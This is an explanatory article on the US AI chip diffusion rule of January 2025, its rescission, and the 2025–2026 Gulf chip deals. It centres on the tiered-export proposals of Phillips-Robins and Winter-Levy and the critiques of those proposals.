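# Alasdair Phillips-Robins on the Trump administration's rescission of the AI diffusion rule

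## The diffusion rule and its rescission, January to May 2025

Alasdair Phillips-Robins is a technology-policy analyst who argued in May 2025 that the Trump administration should simplify the AI diffusion rule and keep its basic structure. The rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last week in office, limited exports of advanced AI chips to most of the world, with different limits for different groups of countries. Phillips-Robins thought several of the limits were wrong, but he expected that some system of country groups would eventually have to return. He doubted that one-off deals with individual governments could replace such a system.

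Phillips-Robins and Sam Winter-Levy, his colleague at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, made the case in *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*. Carnegie published the article on 8 May 2025, a few days before the Commerce Department's press release on the rescission, and the two were weighing options they thought were still open.

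Phillips-Robins was a senior policy adviser to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo from 2023 to 2025, covering AI, semiconductors and export controls, according to his Carnegie Endowment biography. He then became a fellow at Carnegie, which now lists him as a former fellow. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls, issued the diffusion rule under Raimondo. When he defended the rule's structure, he knew the trade-offs well but also had some stake in the result, because the rule was his old department's work.

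### Chip controls before 2025

Training a leading AI model takes many thousands of specialised chips working together, and in January 2025 American companies, above all Nvidia, dominated exports of these chips. A government that decides who may buy them therefore has some say over who can build the strongest models. The rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), cited a US intelligence assessment that AI could serve military and intelligence purposes, help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, support cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. The bureau also expected large benefits, in health care and education for example, if trustworthy users ran the models under secure conditions, so it wanted a system that would allow some chip exports and block others.

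The main tool is the export licence, which is government permission to ship a controlled product to a given buyer, often with conditions. The US government began in October 2022 with China, the most important country under a US arms embargo, and tightened those rules a year later. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* says the rules aimed to restrict China's ability to buy or make chips critical for military advantage. The 2023 package also added licence requirements for several countries in the Middle East and Central Asia, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

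The worry was diversion, the movement of chips from an approved buyer or country to a forbidden one. *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (Winter-Levy, 2025) explained that US officials suspected Chinese institutions might get around the restrictions by setting up data centres under shell companies in countries that could still import chips, or by renting computing power ("compute") from foreign cloud providers.

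Licensing each sale separately was slow. The Emirati company G42 got access to Nvidia chips only after months of negotiation, during which it divested from Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and partnered with Microsoft. Microsoft and the Biden administration both considered the deal a success, but most of those involved found the process frustrating. According to Winter-Levy, officials concluded that they could not repeat it country by country and designed the diffusion rule partly to replace such negotiations with standard approvals.

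### How the rule worked

BIS published the rule on 15 January 2025 as an interim final rule, which lets a regulation take effect while the agency is still collecting comments. The rule formally took effect on 13 January, but companies did not have to comply until 15 May 2025, or until January 2026 for a few of the requirements on data centres.

The rule sorted the world into three groups:

- **Close allies.** Eighteen partners of the United States could buy chips almost without restriction. The list in Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* consists of Canada, five Asia-Pacific partners (Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand) and twelve European countries: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Denmark and Finland.
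- **Arms-embargoed countries.** Macau and 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, stayed effectively cut off, much as before.
- **The middle group.** Everyone else, from India, Israel and Poland to the Gulf states and most of Africa and Latin America, could buy chips up to certain limits.

BIS wrote the limits in "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Most commentators convert this into H100-equivalents, which express performance as a multiple of one Nvidia H100's. Perkins Coie equates the cap of 790 million units for each middle-group country with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, or about 15,800 units per chip.

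Small orders needed no licence. The threshold was 26.9 million units of processing performance per end user per calendar year, according to *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*, a notice from the US Census Bureau, which runs the export filing system. At 15,800 units per H100, that is about 1,700 H100-equivalents, the figure Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy use. The exception did not cover sales through distributors, and buyers had to notify BIS when they reached the limit.

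Anything larger required a licence and counted against the country's cap of about 50,000 H100-equivalents in total for 2025 to 2027. A government could double its cap to about 100,000 by reaching an agreement with Washington. According to the Carnegie Endowment article, most data centres contain far fewer than 50,000 such chips, so the cap left most countries, with the obvious exception of India, room for a good deal of ordinary commercial use.

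The caps were also looser than they look, because chips that went to companies with Validated End User status did not count against the host country's cap. This status gave a company advance approval to install large numbers of chips if it met security and reporting conditions. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* listed checks on ownership, personnel and supply chains, as well as FedRAMP High, the strictest US government security standard for cloud services that handle unclassified data.

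Companies from anywhere except Macau and the arms-embargoed countries could apply for the national version of this status. It gave each company its own allowance in a given country, rising to about 320,000 H100-equivalents by 2027, more than six times the basic cap for the whole country. In return, according to Winter-Levy, companies had to make verifiable security commitments and promise not to use the chips to violate human rights, for example through large-scale surveillance.

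The universal version was open to companies with headquarters in the United States or a close ally, and BIS had the big American cloud providers chiefly in mind. One approval let them build data centres in most of the world, within three limits:

1. US companies had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.
2. No company could put more than 25 percent of it outside the United States and the close allies.
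3. No company could put more than 7 percent of it in any single middle-group country.

Under these limits, a US cloud company with a million H100-equivalents would have had to keep at least 500,000 at home. It could have placed at most 250,000 in the middle group, with at most 70,000 in any one country there, so it would have needed at least four countries to use its full middle-group share. But several such companies could each have placed 70,000 in the same country without using any of that country's cap. The rule most restricted large computing clusters controlled by companies that Washington had not vetted. It also barred even approved companies from building the largest data centres in much of the world, at a threshold that was to rise each year.

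The last part of the rule covered model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, which BIS had never controlled before. Whoever has the weights can run the model, so a country that could not buy the chips to train one might still steal or receive one already trained. The control applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, according to the logistics company TecEx. No model had reached that threshold in January 2025, according to Winter-Levy. Models with published weights were exempt, and the threshold was to rise automatically as those models improved. Companies could not store controlled weights in arms-embargoed countries and could export them only to firms headquartered in the favoured group, under strict cybersecurity standards.

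Oracle called the rule "the most destructive to ever hit the U.S. technology industry", and Nvidia lobbied hard against it. Both companies had chips or cloud services to sell, but the industry also argued on strategic grounds that countries facing American limits and paperwork would turn to Huawei and other Chinese suppliers. Biden officials answered that China could not yet make enough advanced chips for its own needs, let alone export many. The rule had Republican supporters too, including Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, who praised its approach in the *Wall Street Journal* with Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic.

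### The rescission

The Commerce Department announced on 7 May, just before the compliance date, that it would repeal the rule, as MacKenzie reported in *Commerce to Repeal AI Export Controls, Hints at Replacement*. The White House office that reviews regulations received a rescission notice the same day, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Diffusion Rule Recision to OMB* (2025). Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, whose article appeared a day later, wrote that the Trump administration had reportedly not made a final decision. This was already out of date, though nobody outside the government knew what would replace the rule.

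BIS formally announced the rescission in a press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). The department argued mainly that the rule would have stifled American innovation and imposed burdensome requirements on companies, and that it would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule.

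The department gave no cost estimate to support the first reason. The second is partly right. Before 2025 most countries outside the Middle East, Central Asia and the arms-embargoed group could buy advanced chips without a licence, so the rule did leave countries such as India and Poland worse off. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy made much the same complaint and wanted a longer list of favoured countries. But Saudi Arabia and the Emirates had needed licences since 2023, and the rule offered companies there a faster route than they already had. Withdrawing it left them with case-by-case approval, in the same week that the administration announced large chip deals in the Gulf.

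BIS promised to publish a regulation formalising the rescission and to issue a replacement rule "in the future". As Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* noted, it gave neither a timetable nor any indication of what the replacement would contain. In the meantime it issued three guidance documents:

- an alert about the risks of using advanced Chinese chips, in particular Huawei's Ascend models;
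- a warning about the possible consequences of letting US chips train or run Chinese AI models;
- advice to companies on spotting diversion in their supply chains.

BIS uses such guidance to tell companies how it interprets existing law. The guidance could make companies more careful about whom they sold to, but it did not include the diffusion rule's main method, which was to cap the number of chips a country or company could buy.

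Sources give different dates for the announcement because the press release has two versions. The web page is dated 13 May 2025 and the PDF 12 May. They also differ in one verb. On the web page Commerce "announced" a rescission, while in the PDF it "initiated" one, and these imply different things about whether the rule was gone.

### Legal status since May 2025

A press release cannot repeal a regulation, so the diffusion rule remained law for eighteen months after the government said it would not enforce it.

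In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress, to rule on the matter. GAO issued its decision, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), on 12 May 2026. Commerce had told GAO that it had only begun to rescind the diffusion rule, which was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. GAO accepted this but held that the blanket refusal to enforce the rule was itself a new rule, because it suspended licensing and reporting duties for everyone they covered. Under the Congressional Review Act, Commerce should have submitted that policy to Congress before it took effect.

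The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the diffusion rule, since the government has five years to pursue export violations and a future administration might take a different view. There was also confusion about older controls, and on 31 May 2026 BIS had to confirm that a licence requirement from November 2023 still applied to foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

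BIS had meanwhile made one attempt at a replacement, sending a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrawing it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In the government's agenda of planned regulations, BIS had described the project as rescinding "portions" of the diffusion rule and creating a more streamlined framework.

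BIS formally rescinded the diffusion rule on 19 November 2026, when the Federal Register published *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule mainly about Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres. In the same document, BIS confirmed that it had never enforced the diffusion rule. The country caps and the control on model weights are therefore no longer law. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), two parts survive: a licence exception for shipments within the chip-manufacturing supply chain, and the worldwide reach of the provision that lets Washington control advanced chips made abroad with American technology.

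## The May 2025 case for a simpler system of country tiers

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy compared the options for replacing the rule by asking how far each would serve three aims. Winter-Levy had worked these out five months earlier, after dozens of interviews with companies, academics and officials in the United States and abroad. As Winter-Levy (2024), in *The AI Export Dilemma*, described them, they were:

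- **Control:** keeping the most advanced chips and models within the United States and a few close allies. This appeals most to people who expect AI to become far more powerful within a few years.
- **Promotion** (the earlier paper called it "diffusion"): selling American technology widely and quickly, before Chinese suppliers can establish themselves. Its supporters are mainly businesses and analysts who expect AI to spread through the economy over decades.
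- **Leverage:** making other governments give something in return for chips, such as better security, a break with Huawei or a concession unrelated to AI.

In a Carnegie Endowment article of 8 May 2025, Phillips-Robins and his co-author described the diffusion rule as a compromise among control, promotion and leverage. The limits on the largest computing clusters served control, the small-order allowance and advance approvals for cloud companies served promotion, and the offer of a doubled cap in return for a government-to-government agreement served leverage. They argued that every simpler policy would sacrifice at least one of these aims, and that the problems it ignored would come back.

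### What they thought repeal would cost

They thought the lack of any general rule would hurt the United States in four ways. Companies could build the largest data centres wherever land, power and subsidies were most attractive, including in the Gulf. Large buyers in most countries would no longer have to meet security standards to get their chips. Protection against diversion would cover only the places where officials already suspected smuggling. The United States would also have less to bargain with, since a government that can buy all the chips it wants has little reason to drop its Chinese suppliers to get them.

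After the 2023 controls on the Middle East and Central Asia, smuggling appeared in Southeast Asia. By May 2025 the Trump administration seemed ready to add controls on Malaysia and Thailand. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy's main prediction was that smugglers would then move again, perhaps to India, elsewhere in Asia or Latin America. They thought officials would have to keep adding countries until they tired of "playing whack-a-mole" and went back to something like the diffusion rule.

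This is plausible, but they based it on only one earlier shift and did not show that the 2023 controls had caused that shift. Malaysia's data-centre industry was growing very fast at the time, which would have made the country attractive to smugglers anyway. They also did not say when the return to tiers would happen, so the prediction is hard to prove wrong.

They conceded that repealing the rule while keeping the 2022 and 2023 controls was "a reasonable short-term response" to pressure from companies that wanted to sell abroad, and that a return to the rules in force before January 2025 would be "far from the worst outcome". They also accepted that the rule as written would create a lot of work for lawyers. They proposed tiers mainly as what the administration should do once the short-term fix stopped working.

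### Five changes to the rule

Four of their five changes would have loosened the rule, and one would have tightened it.

They wanted to add Israel, Poland, Portugal, Switzerland, Iceland and the rest of the European Union to the list of favoured countries. Ten of the EU's 27 members were already on the list, so it would have grown from 18 countries to at least 38. They argued that these countries posed little smuggling risk and were important markets for American cloud companies, and that excluding them did serious diplomatic harm.

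For Europe, this largely answers the Commerce Department's complaint about "second-tier status". Microsoft's *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep* had made the same complaint about Poland, whose leaders could not be sure of buying more American AI chips just as Washington was pressing Europe to buy more American goods. But a Reuters report in the Taipei Times (2025) put the middle group at about 120 countries, so roughly 100 would have stayed in it.

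The two gave no evidence for their claim that the smuggling risk was low. In *The AI Diffusion Framework*, Barath Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies suggested that Washington had left out some allies because it doubted their ability to enforce export controls, and he listed partners in Eastern Europe among the suspected diversion risks. If smugglers move to wherever controls are loosest, exempting more countries from licensing gives them more places to go.

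They also wanted to tell middle-group countries that they could earn favoured status. The diffusion rule did not mention moving up a group. The chance to move up would give Washington more to offer and weaken the impression that the policy permanently shut out the Global South. Harithas similarly distinguished between telling a country that it was never going to win the AI race and telling it that it may not try.

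The two would have left the conditions for promotion vague, to preserve bargaining power. CSIS wanted clear graduation requirements, with an intermediate group that would get higher caps. Jack Burnham also favoured clear conditions in *Trump Administration Discards Proposed Framework for Preventing Diversion of AI Tech* (2025), published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute. Burnham thought the rule was too rigid, although its controls would probably have done much to keep American technology from China. Burnham proposed publishing the conditions, such as screening foreign investment and harmonising export controls, and letting every customer that met them buy freely. Clear conditions seem better, because a government will find it hard to justify an expensive break with Chinese suppliers if it cannot tell whether that will be enough for promotion.

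The change that tightened the rule concerned small orders. The two thought the licence-free allowance of about 1,700 H100-equivalents a year was more than research and small-scale commercial use typically required. The allowance applied separately to each final recipient, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) noted, so a buyer could multiply it by setting up shell companies. Ten shells could have collected about 17,000 H100-equivalents in a year. For comparison, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on roughly 25,000 of Nvidia's older and less powerful A100 chips.

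Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy proposed an allowance of about 300 chips. Under that limit, the same ten shell companies could have collected only 3,000, and a buyer who wanted 17,000 would have needed 57 of them. Anthropic also wanted a lower allowance. Its *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) valued 1,700 chips at roughly $40 million and warned that smugglers could place repeated orders just under the limit. The Taipei Times reported that the Trump administration was considering an allowance of 500.

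The allowance would then have doubled every year for three years to account for better chips, rising from 300 to 600, 1,200 and 2,400. At that point ten shell companies could have collected 24,000 chips a year, more than under the original rule. Chips do not improve that quickly. CSIS cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that performance doubles every 1.9 years, which would justify an allowance of only about 900 after three years. In the meantime, companies that wanted between 300 and 1,700 chips would have needed licences for the first time, which would have added to the burden that industry was complaining about.

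They also wanted a higher cap for India, which a government-to-government agreement could raise further, but they did not suggest a number. India had about 3 gigawatts of planned data-centre capacity, and its richest man, Mukesh Ambani, had announced a 3-gigawatt campus in Gujarat.

CSIS expected the rule to hit Malaysia even harder. The country was on course for about 3.5 gigawatts by 2027, much of it for Chinese tenants such as ByteDance, TikTok's owner. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy did not propose a higher cap for Malaysia, which makes sense given their worries about smuggling there.

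They also did not propose raising the other countries' caps as chips improved, although they did propose this for small orders. A cap of 50,000 H100-equivalents amounts to only about 13,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, and would have stayed fixed while the leading clusters elsewhere grew. Harithas suggested revising the caps every year.

Finally, they wanted to drop the 7 percent limit for each middle-group country but keep overall limits on how much computing power a trusted cloud company could place outside the United States and close allies. They thought the 7 percent rule added little to national security given those limits and the security conditions. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) pointed out that, under the rule, a company could use most of its 25 percent allowance by putting 7 percent in each of three countries, so it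 would probably choose three large markets and neglect the rest.

Dropping the per-country limit would not help the neglected countries, because a company could then put its whole allowance in one place. A company with a million H100-equivalents in total could place 250,000 in a single middle-group country instead of 70,000, even with the 25 percent limit still in place. The change would suit Oracle, whose planned $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia would probably have exceeded the per-country limit.

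It fits the aim of control less well. Winter-Levy had earlier described the fear that a host government might seize American data centres if it thought a major AI breakthrough was close, much as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956. A limit for each country reduces what any one government could take.

### An American monopoly

The two weighed tiers against three alternatives. One was to bargain with each government separately. Bloomberg Law's *Trump to Rescind Global Chip Curbs, Prep New AI Restrictions* (2025), published the same day as their article, reported that the administration was leaning that way. Another was to require licences for every country, including close allies, and refuse most applications.

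The case for such a monopoly depends on how soon AI becomes decisive. Winter-Levy took the clearest statement of this case from a 2024 memo by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Aschenbrenner thought AI might transform the balance of power within a few years by speeding up science and economic growth and enabling new biological and cyber weapons. If so, even a short lead could be worth more than the lost exports, and data centres abroad would be an obvious target for spies. Saudi agents had already infiltrated Twitter in 2014–2015.

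Exporting large clusters also raises a safety concern, because it could bring more countries into a race that already gives the United States and China reasons to cut corners.

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy had three main objections:

1. **Power.** American companies would struggle to find enough electricity at home quickly enough, and would need sites in countries such as Australia, Canada and Norway. The two thought many worries about power were overblown, but still expected a monopoly to slow construction. CNAS (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, also warned that permitting and regulatory constraints could hold back large data centres in the United States.
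2. **Lost markets.** Some countries require companies to store data locally, and distant data centres respond more slowly. Cloud companies that could not build AI data centres abroad would therefore be at a disadvantage almost everywhere.
3. **Allied retaliation.** Japan and the Netherlands help the United States keep chip-making equipment from China. If Washington cut them off from chips, they might refuse to add restrictions or even lift existing ones, which would let Chinese chipmakers catch up quickly.

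Someone who expects a decisive breakthrough in two or three years may not care much about lost markets. The other two objections are harder to dismiss. A shortage of power would slow American AI development and allied retaliation would speed up China's, so a monopoly could fail even if judged only by the control it gives the United States.

### Repeal without replacement

The opposite course was to repeal the rule without replacing it. The administration could go back to the controls of 2022 and 2023, or it could go further and lift controls on exports to every country outside the arms-embargoed group.

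Oracle's Ken Glueck was the best-known advocate of few restrictions. In *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons*, Glueck (2024) predicted that the draft rule would give most of the world's advanced AI business to China. Brookings made the economic argument that foreign sales pay for investment at home, which produces the next generation of chips. The Cato Institute added, in a comment on the rule, that American developers need data from users around the world to improve their models.

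In a 2024 paper, Winter-Levy also recounted a historical argument on this side, that Britain's export controls on textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution mainly shrank the market for British companies and ultimately helped their foreign competitors. On this view, AI resembles electricity more than the atomic bomb, and the countries that use it widely will gain most.

*Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology-policy think tank, made the fullest case about market share. It argued that Chinese chips could win customers without being as good as American ones, because buyers could make up the difference by using more of them. The Chinese supplier would then be better placed to make later sales.

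The argument is sound in principle, but in early 2025 China did not have the chips. CSIS cited a projection that China would produce 1.8 million of Huawei's leading AI chips by the end of the year, while American AI companies would have 14.3 million much more powerful ones in the United States alone. Winter-Levy had accepted in January that the American advantage might erode as Chinese production grew. None of the five changes would have loosened the caps if that happened.

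Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy objected that repeal would ease the burden on officials and companies only temporarily. Smuggling through third countries would continue, and if the administration kept the 2023 controls, it would still need a policy for licence applications from the Gulf and Central Asia. If it also dropped those controls, it would lose its bargaining power there.

They also expected generous subsidies, flexible regulations and lower wages to draw data centres to countries that did not share American interests. Anthropic compared this to chip manufacturing, where the US share of world production fell from 40 percent in 1990 to 12 percent.

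However, the offshoring that the diffusion rule was meant to prevent was still only a forecast. According to figures CSIS took from the research firm SemiAnalysis, the United States already had more than half of the world's AI data-centre capacity, and the United States and the favoured countries together had more than three quarters. The rule required American cloud companies to keep almost exactly these shares, which suggests that its limits would have placed little burden on the industry as a whole at first.

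The lack of a replacement caused trouble for industry. In *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* (December 2025), ITIF welcomed the end of the "most onerous" controls but complained that the Trump administration still had no clear and consistent policy, so chip companies could not plan.

### Enforcement, paperwork and resentment

Some objections apply to almost any system of tiers with caps. ITIF gave an example in which a country may import 25,000 chips a year and three American companies each ask to ship 10,000. The US government has to decide whose orders to cut, and has to track every company's sales to know when the country has reached its cap. Moving some 20 countries into the favoured group would have reduced this work, but the revised tiers would still have had caps for the remaining countries.

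In *Trump's Reversal on AI Diffusion Controls Raises New Questions*, Bean, of the think tank ORF America, agreed with critics that the rule was hard to enforce, too broad and too rigid. Bean also stressed that Chinese companies could still rent chips in foreign data centres. The diffusion rule had tried to address this, partly by making approved cloud companies check their customers, but none of the five changes went further.

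Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy said they wanted tougher action against smuggling, but the only specific measure they proposed was the smaller licence-free allowance. Anthropic asked for more enforcement funding, and CSIS suggested automated tracking of chip shipments. Either measure would have partly addressed this omission.

Their answer to complaints about paperwork was also incomplete. Nvidia's Ned Finkle called the rule a "200+ page regulatory morass" (Fortune, 2025), and CSIS counted 19 separate requirements for a cloud company seeking universal approval. The two replied that the rule was complex because the problem was complex. The problem's complexity may justify having several country groups, but it does not show that all 19 requirements were necessary, and they did not say which they would cut.

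ITIF and Bean also warned that American limits could push partners towards China. Favouring more countries and giving others a way to move up a tier would reduce that risk but not remove it, since most countries would still depend on Washington's goodwill. Harithas thought many of them would choose neither side and would work together on cheaper, mid-range chips and open-source models of their own. That would take years, but it would gradually weaken the bargaining power that tiers are supposed to give Washington.

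Critics also proposed alternatives that the May article did not discuss. Microsoft wanted to abolish the caps and stop putting friendly countries in a second tier, while keeping the security standards and the restrictions on how customers could use AI. This would have kept most of the protection at approved data centres but removed the limit on how much frontier computing power could be located abroad.

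ITIF preferred to control only the largest clusters, of 100,000 to 400,000 chips, which few companies can afford and which satellites can sometimes detect. That would have limited frontier computing power abroad with far less paperwork, but it would have done little about smugglers, who can collect chips in much smaller batches.

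## Bilateral deals and the Gulf, May 2025 to July 2026

The remaining alternative that Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy discussed in their Carnegie Endowment article of 8 May 2025 was for Washington to do without a general system and bargain with each government separately. They had some sympathy for this option because they also wanted Washington to use chips as leverage, but they doubted that Washington could negotiate enough good deals without general rules to fall back on.

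### The case for separate deals

In 2025 a government that wanted a very large AI data centre had little choice but to buy American chips. In *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* (Just Security, early June 2025), Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy cited reports that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC would make about 400,000 of Huawei's AI chips that year, probably too few to meet demand even in China. CSIS had cited a projection of 1.8 million, so the figure was uncertain, but exports were tiny. The first planned deployment of Huawei AI chips outside China, in Malaysia, involved 3,000 chips.

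Washington could therefore ask for a lot, and ask each government for something different. The Gulf states have huge sovereign wealth funds, so the obvious request was that they stop investing in China's AI and semiconductor industries. Washington could ask India to lower its trade barriers, switch from Russian to American oil and gas, and crack down on chip smuggling. A tier system makes such tailoring difficult because it applies the same rules to every country in a group.

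The administration could have strengthened its position by requiring licences for every country and then offering relief in return for concessions. This also suited Trump, who was already negotiating tariffs country by country.

Some supporters thought refusing to deal was the bigger risk. Soliman (2025), of the Middle East Institute in Washington, argued that turning away willing partners such as the Emirates and Saudi Arabia would leave a vacuum for China to fill. Because Chinese chips were so scarce, that danger did not seem immediate, and Washington had time to negotiate.

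### Too few officials

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy's first objection was that the government did not have enough people. Officials at the State and Commerce departments would have to work out how badly each country wanted chips, design suitable terms and keep them up to date as the technology changed. They would have to do this dozens of times, alongside many trade negotiations.

The Microsoft–G42 deal had taken months, which was not an encouraging precedent. The Biden administration never reached the broader agreement it wanted with the Emirati government.

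Where there was no deal, companies would have to apply for individual licences. The departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State can each review an application and vote to refuse it or attach conditions. A large request may go through many rounds of questions. If staff disagree, they can pass the dispute up to more senior officials, in theory as far as the president. The two thought that reviewing thousands of applications this way, with no general policy to guide the reviewers, was "a recipe for exporting nothing at all".

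They expected either lopsided deals or a standstill. US negotiators might give away valuable technology for something minor, such as extra purchases of American soybeans, or they might overestimate how much other countries wanted chips, fail to reach agreements and eventually lose customers to China.

The two predicted a standstill because they assumed that every country would need licences, which the administration never required. After the rescission, BIS enforced the chip licence requirement mainly for countries that had already needed licences. The Gulf, with a few governments and a few very large buyers, was therefore a much easier test than the one they had in mind.

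The Microsoft–G42 deal is also weaker evidence for careful negotiation than it looks. G42 gave up its stakes in Chinese companies such as ByteDance, which helped make Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment possible. But according to Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals*, control of those stakes passed to a new investment vehicle. The Emirati national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, controls both that vehicle and G42.

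### The "hard bargain"

On the same day as the Carnegie article, the two set out terms for the Gulf in Foreign Policy. In *Don’t Offshore American AI to the Middle East* (2025), they warned that the administration was considering the export of hundreds of thousands or even millions of chips to Saudi Arabia and the Emirates. They proposed a more limited deal:

- American companies could build some data centres with local partners such as G42, but would have to keep their largest and most sophisticated ones elsewhere.
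- Emirati companies could buy only enough chips to train models one generation behind the best.
- Gulf governments would stop investing in China's AI and semiconductor sectors.
- They would also pass their own export-control laws, keep American technology separate from Chinese technology, and let US officials and companies check how the systems were used.

The first two terms would have reproduced much of the diffusion rule for the Gulf, and the others added concessions that would be hard to require in a general rule.

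They wanted strict terms partly because of the Gulf's ties to Beijing. China was the Emirates' largest trading partner outside oil, and the two countries' air forces had trained together in Xinjiang. The authors also found it revealing that China had not protested when G42 cut its ties with Huawei. This is weak evidence, since Beijing may have wanted to avoid a quarrel with an important partner.

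Their other argument was economic. American AI companies were already trying to buy every chip they could find, so selling chips to Gulf companies would leave fewer for them. If Washington allowed only American companies to build in the Gulf, their competitors might feel they had to follow for the cheap energy and capital.

### Four tests for a deal

Trump announced the Gulf deals within days of the rescission. In *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries*, published on 16 May, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) proposed judging the deals by the number of chips, who received them, the security conditions and the concessions the Gulf countries made.

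**Chip numbers.** They considered tens of thousands of chips over two to three years a manageable risk if the main aim was to keep frontier AI development in the United States. That many chips would be enough for nuclear weapons modelling or sophisticated intelligence analysis, but they thought it impractical to restrict such small numbers when customers could rent similar clusters remotely. More than about 400,000 H100-equivalents over two years would put Saudi or Emirati companies on course to have frontier-scale data centres. More than a million for one company by 2027 could be enough for the world's largest training cluster. The largest at the time, built by Elon Musk's xAI, had about 200,000 H100s.

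They wanted the chips to go to several competing companies rather than one state-backed champion. If a few companies were to get most of the chips, they wanted these to be subsidiaries of American companies or joint ventures with them, so that Washington could hold an American company responsible.

**Security.** Companies receiving large numbers of chips would cut their financial ties to China, remove Chinese equipment, report regularly on where the chips were, and ask permission before passing them on. Chinese customers could rent the chips remotely, but not to train advanced models or for military purposes. The two thought a complete ban on remote access would split the digital world further and make Chinese customers less dependent on foreign cloud services.

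Their priority was again concessions on Gulf investment in Chinese technology, but they also suggested asking for an end to joint military exercises with China. They gave little weight to promises of investment in the United States because the totals often include projects already under way.

Saudi Arabia's first order easily passed the first test. Humain, the country's new state-backed AI company, was to buy 18,000 of Nvidia's latest chips, the GB200s, equivalent to about 45,000 H100s at the authors' rate of 2.5 H100s per GB200.

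The Emirati deal was far larger. According to press reports, the UAE could import 500,000 chips a year, with one fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies operating there. The reports did not make clear whether this meant 500,000 of the newest chips or the equivalent in older ones. The following conversion, which Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy did not publish, applies their rate to both readings.

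| H100-equivalents | If the 500,000 are H100-equivalents | If the 500,000 are GB200s |
|---|---:|---:|
| G42, one year | 100,000 | 250,000 |
| G42, two years | 200,000 | 500,000 |
| All buyers in the Emirates, two years | 1,000,000 | 2,500,000 |

On the first reading, G42 would get half the number that worried the authors. On the second, it would pass their threshold in less than two years. Lawfare described the chips as Nvidia's most advanced, which favours the second reading.

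Most of the chips would belong to American companies, which helps with the second test. But the plan was to put them on one 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, with room for up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips. In June, the two warned that a single national project might control all the chips, especially if G42 owned the campus and American companies only rented space.

They could not apply the other two tests properly, because nobody had published the security terms or the penalties for breaking them. They also noted that leverage could shift after a deal. Washington could withhold licences, but the Gulf states could freeze payments, return to Chinese suppliers or even try to seize the chips.

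### Slow deliveries and the Iran war

The chips arrived slowly. Buyers in the Gulf still needed licences, and BIS reportedly granted the first ones only in early October 2025. These were for American customers in the Emirates, according to *Renewed Indications of U.S.-Gulf AI Alignment*, an analysis by AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf.

In November, the Commerce Department approved 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for G42 and Humain. Phillips-Robins, Winter-Levy and Andrew Leber reported in Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) that this was enough for a 100-megawatt data centre in each country. Leber is an assistant professor at Tulane University and studies Middle Eastern politics, according to Just Security's author page.

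The figure was probably 35,000 for each company. The Abu Dhabi plan implies about 2 kilowatts per chip, so 35,000 chips would use 70 megawatts, and half that number would use 35. At 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, each company could buy about 87,500 H100-equivalents, or roughly 135,000 if all the chips were the faster GB300s. Both totals are well below the 400,000 threshold. The companies had hoped for far more chips. G42 had sought 100,000 a year, and Humain had advertised 600,000 over three years.

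The three authors gave several reasons for the delay. Commerce reportedly pressed the Emirates to deliver on their investment pledges before it approved sales, and it attached security and reporting requirements. The State Department hinted at concerns about sensitive technology, and members of Congress worried about Emirati ties with China. The November approvals came after Sheikh Tahnoon paid about $500 million for a share of a cryptocurrency business started by relatives of Trump and of his envoy, Steve Witkoff. The authors suggested that such financial ties may have helped the Emirates, but they did not show that the purchase affected the licences.

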